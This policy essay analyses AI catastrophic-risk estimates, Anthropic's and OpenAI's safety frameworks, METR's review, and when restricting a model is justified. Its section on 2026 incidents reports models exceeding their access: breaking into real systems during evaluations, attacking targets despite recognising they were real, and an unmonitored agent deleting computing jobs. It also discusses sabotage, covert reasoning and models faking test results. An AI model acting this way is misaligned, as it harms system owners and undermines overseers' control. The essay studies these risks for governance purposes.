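| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

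"Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. With pragmatic protections, environmental harm and unemployment also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Some fall in the estimates was almost guaranteed, because the second question assumed extra protection. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because one expert may have imagined a strict licensing system and another a set of voluntary guidelines. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid steering people towards a particular number, and they accept that this made the comparison noisier. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts about two specific safeguards, so their answers are more useful to anyone deciding what to do.

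### Whether the 24 probabilities add up

If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, the chance that at least one would do so would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They didn't ask about the combined probability, and they point out that catastrophes are probably correlated.

The categories also overlap. If a terrorist used a model to make a virus that killed 2 million people, the deaths would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. They could arguably count under competition too, if the developer had rushed the model's release to beat a rival.

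The probabilities can be added even though the risks overlap, and their sum is the average number of risks that would turn catastrophic. Using the published figures for the highest risks and the minimums for the rest, the sum is at least 2.5. The survey results are consistent with some catastrophe being nearly certain, but also with a 21.5% chance of a single disaster so broad that it counts under about 12 of the 24 headings. The total isn't any one person's opinion, because different experts rated different risks.

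### How broad the definition was

The survey's harm thresholds are $100 billion or 1 million deaths, a ratio of $100,000 per death, compared with $20 million per death under California's law. An event could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. A slow loss of $300 billion a year in wages would easily count, though it falls outside nearly every developer's or legislator's definition.

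Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot test, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Even the new threshold may be low, because a harm costing just over $20 billion a year would pass it within five years if an expert added up losses over the whole period.

Other answers probably reflect harm that can't be measured in money. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of becoming catastrophic, though it's hard to see how it would kill a million people by 2030. They may have been thinking of damage to democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples within one severity level may not be equally bad, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths rather than 1 million.

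So the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 1.5% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, even with much more capable AI. That is at most about 7% over five years, for a death toll a tenth as large. The rest of the 21% must come from other kinds of attack, financial losses, or a more worried group of experts.

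### Who answered, and how people judge small chances

This group may well have been more worried than most, because people who think AI is dangerous are probably more willing to spend hours on a survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues traced invitations to 826 people, 163 of whom (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. Nearly four-fifths of all participants were from Europe or North America.

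Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Specialists know more about a danger than outsiders do, but they probably also chose to study it because it seemed serious. Excessive reliance on AI ranked 8th when all the experts picked their top three concerns from the full list, but 20th for severity among the people who rated it.

The form of the question may have raised the low probabilities. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put something in each, and few will write 0.1 in the last one. Averaging then gives the highest answers a lot of weight. If 80 experts said 1% and 20 said 50%, the average would be 10.8%, although four out of five thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report averages, and the experts they surveyed disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes. Misalignment was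 among the risks with more disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to the lack of any historical rate.

Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. This is weak agreement, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet that standard.

The ranking of the risks is no more reliable than the percentages. The average severity scores of the top five lie between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so a few different participants could have changed the order. The survey is decent evidence that many people who study AI risk consider a catastrophe within five years a serious possibility, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the chance is closer to 1% or 20%.

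### Anthropic's argument for a rating

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives verbal ratings for four threats: sabotage by a model, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new ones. For each threat, Anthropic assesses both the marginal risk from its own models and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

For sabotage, the argument combines what the model can do, what it tends to do and what would stop it. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time, was too unreliable on long, complex tasks to carry out an elaborate plan, and could do little reasoning without revealing it in writing. Tests had found no consistent dangerous goals, and Anthropic didn't believe the model was deceptive enough to have faked the results. Anthropic also relied on monitoring and security controls as safeguards. It rated the risk "very low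 but not negligible". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had used almost the same phrase the previous October.

The August report turns this into a formula, as Mowshowitz describes. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

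Anthropic fills in the formula with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". In an invented example, a 10% chance of misalignment, a 10% chance that misalignment would lead to catastrophe, and safeguards that stop 90% of cases would give a risk of 1 in 1,000.

All three factors depend on the claim that current models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. If that claim is wrong, the tests are more likely to have missed dangerous misalignment, which is also more likely to succeed and less likely to set off an alarm. Changing the invented numbers to 20%, 20% and 50% to reflect this raises the risk to 1 in 50, which is 20 times higher. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail along with this one.

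### METR's check on automated research

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines one of the four February ratings in detail, Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers, and treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the relevant automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

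The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, which it considered closer to "very low".

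Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's report said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, though it received only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can bias a survey, even if the follow-up is friendly.

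METR also disputed the inference that a model is low risk if it cannot fully automate research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the overall direction.

METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It eventually agreed because its own tests supported the rating and months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a scientific field. The rating was therefore probably correct, but Anthropic's report alone gave readers little reason to trust it.

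METR's review had limits too. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although the company removed nothing, and the review doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview or anything more capable. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, includes rules for external reviews. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, could have requested an external review for the August report but hadn't.

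For that report, Anthropic used a new test based on research problems its staff had already solved. Model 2, an unreleased model for internal use, found the cause of 62.8% of them. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A percentage is easier to track over time than the opinions of 16 colleagues, but it measures ability rather than harm. Anthropic wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" that automated research would lead to disaster.

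### From "very low" to "low"

According to The Next Web, Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and the report covers events up to 15 July. The August ratings below are given as reported in an outside commentary by a security blogger, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, later called misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
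| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic doesn't use the words very consistently. The commentary describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", but the February report rates it "very low" in the summary table and "low for the time being" in the main text. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, the system card for Mythos 5 stated that alignment risk "remains" low, two months before Anthropic announced that it had raised its rating to "low".

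Neither report appears to tie the words to a probability or a period of time. Mowshowitz writes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, and that he would lean towards "medium" for misalignment. Other fields do define such words. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. On that scale, the 9% chance of catastrophe from misalignment in the Delphi study would be "very unlikely", yet Saeri and colleagues point out that 10% over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. Without a number, readers can't tell whether the risk Anthropic calls "low" is acceptable.

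Readers also can't tell how much the risk rose. According to a report carried by Webull, Anthropic said that its arguments would probably still support "very low" for misalignment, but that it chose the higher rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. Greater uncertainty is a good reason for a higher estimate. If an argument implies a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is really 5%, the overall risk is about 0.6%, six times the original figure. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low" by itself, so the total could hardly be "very low".

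The higher rating for known weapons has a more concrete cause, the 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters, which affected about 50,000 contractors. The setting that caused it also turned off the records of what the filters would have caught, so Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it rated the risk "very low" in February. It has since changed that rating to "low". Anthropic found no worrying misuse, so the original rating may not have been far wrong, but it rested partly on a false belief about the safeguards.

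### What the incidents of 2026 add

Unlike simulations, the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models provide evidence that models attack real systems when nobody has told them to.

Anthropic describes its models' actions as misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given. In one case, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation. When Anthropic altered the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked them, so confusion about the setting doesn't fully explain its actions.

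The incidents provide some rates of how often models misbehave, but these differ by a factor of almost 4,000. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one challenge 122 times with several models, after giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In 10 of the runs, or 8%, a model acted against real targets. Mowshowitz describes 141,006 cases in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during evaluations. Three of these, or about 1 in 47,000, led to breaches. An analyst who wanted a single rate could justify nearly any figure between the two.

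The lower rate is also accurate only if Anthropic noticed every case. It found the three breaches only when it went back through old evaluations after OpenAI's incident. This casts doubt on a claim the August report relies on heavily, that Anthropic would have seen signs of serious misalignment by now.

The losses were far below any catastrophic threshold. Some people find this reassuring, while others see the incidents as near misses, like two aircraft that pass too close. The comparison is partly fair, because a large disaster could also begin with a flaw in the isolation of a test and a model that goes too far to finish its task. But the model would also have to keep going for much longer, withstand attempts to stop it, and reach systems that many people depend on. No model did all of that in these incidents. Even a long run of minor incidents would not rule out a large disaster, because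 the next models will be more capable.

A post on Redwood Research's blog argues that current alignment assessments aren't critical, because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That is probably the best argument for a low rating today. It relies on the models' limited capabilities, so it gets weaker with each new model, however well behaved that model seems.

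Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic concentrates on deliberate harm, while most of the damage in OpenAI's incidents was incidental, including some to its own training process. The objection is only partly fair, because Anthropic's April definition covers the side effects of a misaligned action. However, that definition and the August report both exclude "honest mistakes". The February report had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, so Anthropic narrowed the category between the two ratings.

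The difference matters for at least one incident at Anthropic, in which an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If Anthropic is right, the incident doesn't count towards its misalignment rating, and neither would a similar mistake that shut down a power grid.

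## When an estimated harm justifies a restriction

Anthropic rated the risk from its models "low" in August 2026, and in November it still delayed training the next one. A rating can't settle whether a developer should hold a model back, because that also depends on what the restriction would achieve and what it would cost. A complete argument for a restriction has five premises:

1. The model has a dangerous capability, or the developer can't show that it doesn't.
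2. That capability opens a path to catastrophic harm.
3. Existing tools don't already open the same path.
4. Safeguards would leave too much residual risk.
5. The restriction prevents more harm than it causes.

If all five premises are true, the developer should restrict the model. The first four don't have to be certain. A developer that is 80% confident in each of them, and whose doubts about each are independent, should be only about 41% confident that all four hold. But if the possible harm is large enough, 41% is sufficient, so the decision depends heavily on the fifth premise.

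### A capability nobody can rule out

No test can prove that a capable model lacks an ability, so a developer that restricts whatever it can't rule out could end up restricting every new model. Anthropic is already close to this position in biology, where it described a "zone of ambiguity" when it introduced the third version of its policy in February 2026. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Longer studies haven't resolved the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

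The "cannot rule out" rule still makes sense when the restriction causes little disruption. Anthropic found that it could run its filters against weapons questions at a reasonable cost, and a 5% chance that the model has the dangerous capability might well justify them. Halting all work on a model is far more disruptive and should require a higher probability. A developer therefore has to estimate that probability to apply the rule sensibly, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such an estimate for the models it restricted. Outside testers can't prove that a capability is absent either, but they can help because they have less reason to stop looking early. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate Astra before release, according to Help Net Security.

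### From capability to catastrophe

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, consider many AI disaster scenarios speculative. They want analysts to examine each step leading to a disaster, and use a 2025 RAND study of human extinction as their example. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few usable warheads exist, but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing huge amounts of greenhouse gas. The writers ask why an AI system that could take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads.

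This is a fair criticism of extinction scenarios, but thousands of deaths is far short of extinction. Most threat models for misuse start from things that have already happened, such as terrorists seeking biological weapons or criminals breaking into companies. The two writers accept that people could use AI to do terrible damage. They are more sceptical about misaligned models, and point out that every high-profile incident involved a model in training or testing. That's true, but Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in any test, and much of what developers restricted in late 2026 was training and testing.

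The second premise is therefore better supported for misuse than for loss of control, where the steps from a break-in during a test to a catastrophe are still largely conjecture.

### What attackers can get elsewhere

Restricting a model prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help from another one. The main alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If the same lag applied to a dangerous capability, a restriction would delay attackers by about three months. For a model that would add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, that delay would avoid only about a quarter of a point.

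But that estimate comes from general tests, and the lag for a particular skill, such as finding flaws in a browser, could be much longer or shorter. A three-month lag can also be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its own safeguards in this situation. Among other conditions, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and must share information to show that its own safeguards are still stronger. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as "the foundation" of its approach, so the clause appears to remain in force while the company rewrites the document.

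Critics attacked the clause as soon as it appeared. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that it signalled a coming race to the bottom and that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI's conditions partly answer him, because a company that must always stay safer than its rival can't start such a race, though it can still lower its own safeguards after a rival does.

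If each developer assesses only its own marginal risk, developers can also cause an increase in risk together that none of them is counted as responsible for. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.2% if neither of two companies releases a model, and 1% if one or both do. Once both have released their models, neither model adds any risk given the other, but together they have added 0.8 percentage points.

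OpenAI avoids this problem when it decides whether a capability is dangerous, because it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. But the problem returns when it decides how strong the safeguards should be. Anthropic relies on procedure instead. Under version 3.1 of its policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also give their approval. The company must then explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to use the marginal-risk argument without scrutiny, but they don't make the argument more valid.

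### Whether safeguards are enough

Instead of withholding the model, a developer could release it with more safeguards and fix weaknesses as users find them. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that one failure doesn't lead to disaster. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1 attack in 1,000 gets through. But if there is also a 1% chance that one cause disables all three, about 1 in 90 does. In one such case, the setting that turned off Anthropic's biological filters for its contractors also turned off the records that might have revealed the gap.

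The developers' statements support the fourth premise for their strongest models. In November, OpenAI wrote that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found it "currently not possible" to secure a model's weights against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

It is harder to say how much residual risk is too much. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without a specified level, a company could use the same test results to justify either releasing a model or withholding it.

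### The break-even point

The simplest test of the fifth premise compares the expected loss that a restriction prevents with the benefits that people lose because of it. A restriction pays if

reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the restriction

Suppose a restriction costs $1 billion in lost benefits and the feared loss is $200 billion. The restriction is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of the loss by more than 0.5 percentage points ($1 billion / $200 billion = 0.005). Lowering the probability from 2% to 1.4% would be enough, but eliminating a 0.4% risk would not.

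The break-even point depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Feared loss | Reduction needed to justify a cost of $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 percentage point |
| $200 billion | 0.5 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.1 points |
| $17.5 trillion (2.5 million deaths at $7 million each) | 0.006 points |

Current estimates are far too rough to detect a change of half a percentage point. In the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, human experts and language models sometimes disagreed more than tenfold about how much AI would increase the total loss. Suppose the best guess for the yearly chance of a $200 billion cyberattack is 1%, but the true chance could be ten times lower or higher. A restriction that halved the risk would then lower it by between 0.05 and 5 percentage points, or from a tenth of the break-even reduction to ten times it.

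Epidemic forecasts have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey, the median forecast fell by 0.1 percentage points when people learned the result of one laboratory trial, and that drop is equal to the break-even point for a $1 trillion loss.

Waiting for more data wouldn't settle the question either, because even a hundred years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 0.5% rather than 1%.

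The calculation is more useful when the loss is enormous. If an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, a restriction that costs $1 billion is worth the money if it removes one-fiftieth of that risk. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, but a developer that wanted to skip the restriction would have to argue that the reduction was even smaller. That could be true if similar models were freely available. For a $200 billion cyberattack, the calculation could favor either restricting the model or leaving it unrestricted.

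### The loss to defenders

Restricting a model that is good at hacking also affects the people who use it to find and fix security flaws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that people misuse or build carelessly. If so, one drawback of a restriction is a higher risk of the attacks it is meant to prevent.

In the $200 billion example, suppose that withholding a model from attackers lowers the yearly risk by 0.6 percentage points, but withholding it from defenders raises the risk by 0.3 points. The net reduction of 0.3 points is worth $600 million, less than the $1 billion cost, so the restriction fails the test even though it reduces the risk.

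Suppose the developer gives the model to selected defenders, which preserves two-thirds of their benefit. The increase falls to 0.1 points, and the net reduction reaches the break-even point of 0.5. Limited access probably also forfeits fewer benefits. This is a good argument for the kind of access OpenAI planned for Astra, provided that the selected defenders include the people who maintain the most vulnerable systems. A small hospital, for example, might be attacked before it gets access.

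### The argument against pausing alone

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues more broadly against promising to pause regardless of what other companies do, because the risk to society depends on all developers. It argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued with weak ones, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI develops, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

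Anthropic still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. If even one careless rival is close behind, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. Most people worry about that situation, so the promises may rarely apply.

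The argument against pausing development has two weaknesses. Every developer can make it, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses, even if each would prefer that everyone did. It also applies only to stopping development, which is one kind of restriction among several. For example, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months and could still use the model for its own safety research.

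The blogger Scott Alexander argued against unilateral pauses. In reply, Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company pausing alone can make its pause conditional. The company would stop work on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed.

An invented example shows why the condition matters. Suppose one company's pause raises the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points if its rivals carry on, and lowers it by 1 point if they join. The pause then reduces the risk on average if the chance that they join is above 9%. If the company limits the increase to 0.03 points by ending the pause early when nobody joins, a 3% chance is enough. Nobody knows the real figures, but Anthropic's argument covers only the case where the others carry on.

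Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes developers can make the risks very small if they slow down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that slowing down within one country would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win.

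The size of the lead also matters to Anthropic's plan. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), interprets the company's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using its lead to do alignment research. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices, but expects the lead to be less than a month by the time that research begins. Anthropic's six-week delay is already longer than that. The company delayed alone, and evidently judged the lost time acceptable.

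### Three decision rules

The break-even test applies the first rule, expected value, which is to pick the option with the best average result. The test includes a model's benefits as well as its dangers, but it requires three numbers that nobody knows well. It also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $200 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $200 million, although many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble.

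The second rule is a fixed ceiling on risk. American nuclear regulators aim for less than a 1-in-10,000 chance per reactor per year of serious damage to the core. Aviation regulators require aircraft makers to show that a catastrophic failure is no likelier than about one in a billion per hour of flight. In March 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compared such ceilings with Anthropic's first policy. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, they reported these limits:

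| Ceiling | Chance per year | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Most tolerant | 1 in 10,000 | Set by Britain's Health and Safety Executive in 1991, which later made it ten times stricter |
| Strictest | 1 in 10 billion | Used by the Czech Republic for hazardous facilities; possibly unrealistic for many of them |
| "Broadly acceptable" | Generally 100 times lower than the maximum | Set by standards bodies alongside the maximum |

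Anderson-Samways and colleagues tentatively suggested that Anthropic use the maximum range to trigger its strictest protections and the lower range to trigger the level below. The limits would apply to a model's risk before safeguards, so a model that exceeded one would need stronger protection but not necessarily a ban. The researchers also wanted lower limits for larger disasters. If the limit falls in proportion to the rise in deaths, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths becomes 1 in 10 million for 1 million deaths.

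By this standard, Anthropic's early thresholds looked far too high. Its provisional threshold for the strictest protections against misuse was AI becoming the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited an estimate that the yearly risk of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people was already above 1% without AI. AI could therefore have added a risk 100 times the highest ceiling before the threshold applied. A threshold defined relative to other risks also moves with them. If the risk without AI rose to 10%, AI could add another 10% before reaching the threshold. Anthropic no longer uses that threshold, but the objection applies to any argument from marginal risk.

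A ceiling on risk removes the need to estimate benefits, but it makes the probability harder to check. Evidence that can't distinguish 0.5% from 1% can't show that a risk is below 0.01%. Nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves and combine their failure rates, but developers have no comparable data on terrorists or misaligned models. If the ceiling applies to each company separately, twelve companies that each stay just below 0.01% could together create a risk of about 0.12%.

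The third rule is precaution, which favours a restriction when the worst case is irreversible, even if nobody can estimate its probability. The best argument for it is that, unlike a pandemic, a delay is reversible. A delay also gives testers time to learn more. A three-month delay that costs $250 million is worth it if it gives testers at least a 1-in-800 chance of discovering and preventing a $200 billion loss.

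Taken literally, however, precaution forbids almost everything, even a pause. If one company paused alone, a careless rival might build the most powerful AI first, and that could be irreversible too. The rule should therefore apply only with some minimum evidence that the worst case is realistic. It is most convincing for temporary delays and for decisions about publishing a model's weights, because a company can't take back weights it has published.

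The three rules can give different results. In a hypothetical case, two models would each cost $1 billion to restrict. One adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a cyberattack that does $200 billion of damage and kills 1,000 people. The other adds 0.008 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million.

| Rule | Cyberattack | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Don't restrict: prevents about $0.2 billion of expected loss | Restrict: prevents about $1.4 billion |
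| Flat ceiling of 0.01% a year for 1,000 deaths or more | Restrict | Don't restrict |
| Precaution | Unclear: the economy recovers, but the dead don't | Restrict |

The flat ceiling gives the wrong answer for the epidemic because it is the same for 2.5 million deaths as for 1,000. Lower ceilings for larger disasters would fix that. For now, expected value and precaution both support restricting models that pose severe biological risks, so it matters little which rule a developer prefers there, though it does matter for cyberattacks.

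### Motives and missing harms

Some people think warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them. The *Breakthrough Journal* mentions the suspicion that AI companies want to slow down because they can't sustain their enormous spending. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says the slowdown may be a "strategic retreat" and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for market dominance before listing their shares.

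AI companies could benefit from a coordinated slowdown, or from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so self-interest may explain why some support these measures. It is a weaker explanation when a company delays its own model while its rivals carry on, because that company loses customers and revenue. A self-interested warning can still be true, so the motive is a reason to check the evidence rather than dismiss it.

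Other critics think the companies worry about too few harms. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, also called the change a mistake. An unnamed safety researcher defended the change, arguing that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

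That is a sensible reason to use different tools against persuasion, but it doesn't show that the harm is small. OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes damage that builds up slowly, such as a loss of trust in elections. By the time such damage is obvious, a restriction on one model would achieve little.

The most serious criticism is that the company that profits from a model also decides whether it is safe. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally make the final decision. Homeland Security Newswire compares the situation to Boeing's, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led the company to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. The estimates of harm are so uncertain that an executive can choose one that suits the company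 without lying.

The companies partly accept this. Anthropic's policy says that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. Outside judges would have less to gain from choosing the lowest estimate, though they wouldn't make the estimates more precise.

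### Making developers pay for the harm

Another approach is strict liability, which doesn't require officials or companies to agree on a probability. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes that developers pay for the harm their models cause, whatever precautions they took. In most American injury cases, a victim must show that the defendant was careless, but courts make an exception for activities such as blasting with dynamite, which stay dangerous even when everyone is careful. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in the same category because no safeguard can fully remove its risk to computer systems. He would let victims claim full damages from either the company that hosts a model or the person who uses it.

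Judges and juries would no longer have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months. The developer would have a reason to make the break-even calculation honestly, using information that outsiders don't have. If it expected to pay for a $200 billion loss, lowering the probability of that loss by 0.5 percentage points would be worth $1 billion to the company.

Strict liability works only if the company can pay. If it would go bankrupt after paying $50 billion, the same reduction in risk is worth only $250 million to it, and a $1 billion restriction no longer makes financial sense. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in 2026, but much of that value would disappear after a catastrophe caused by its model. Even the full $965 billion is about an eighteenth of the harm from 2.5 million deaths, which comes to $17.5 trillion at $7 million each. Strict liability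 is therefore a better incentive to prevent break-ins like those of 2026 than to prevent the disasters that safety frameworks address.

It could also make developers too cautious. They would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, since a hospital that avoids an attack doesn't share the savings with the company whose model found the flaw. Courts might also reject it. Porcaro acknowledges that judges have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for activities that risk physical injury or property damage, whereas most AI incidents so far have involved data or money. State legislatures could extend it by statute, but victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused their loss.
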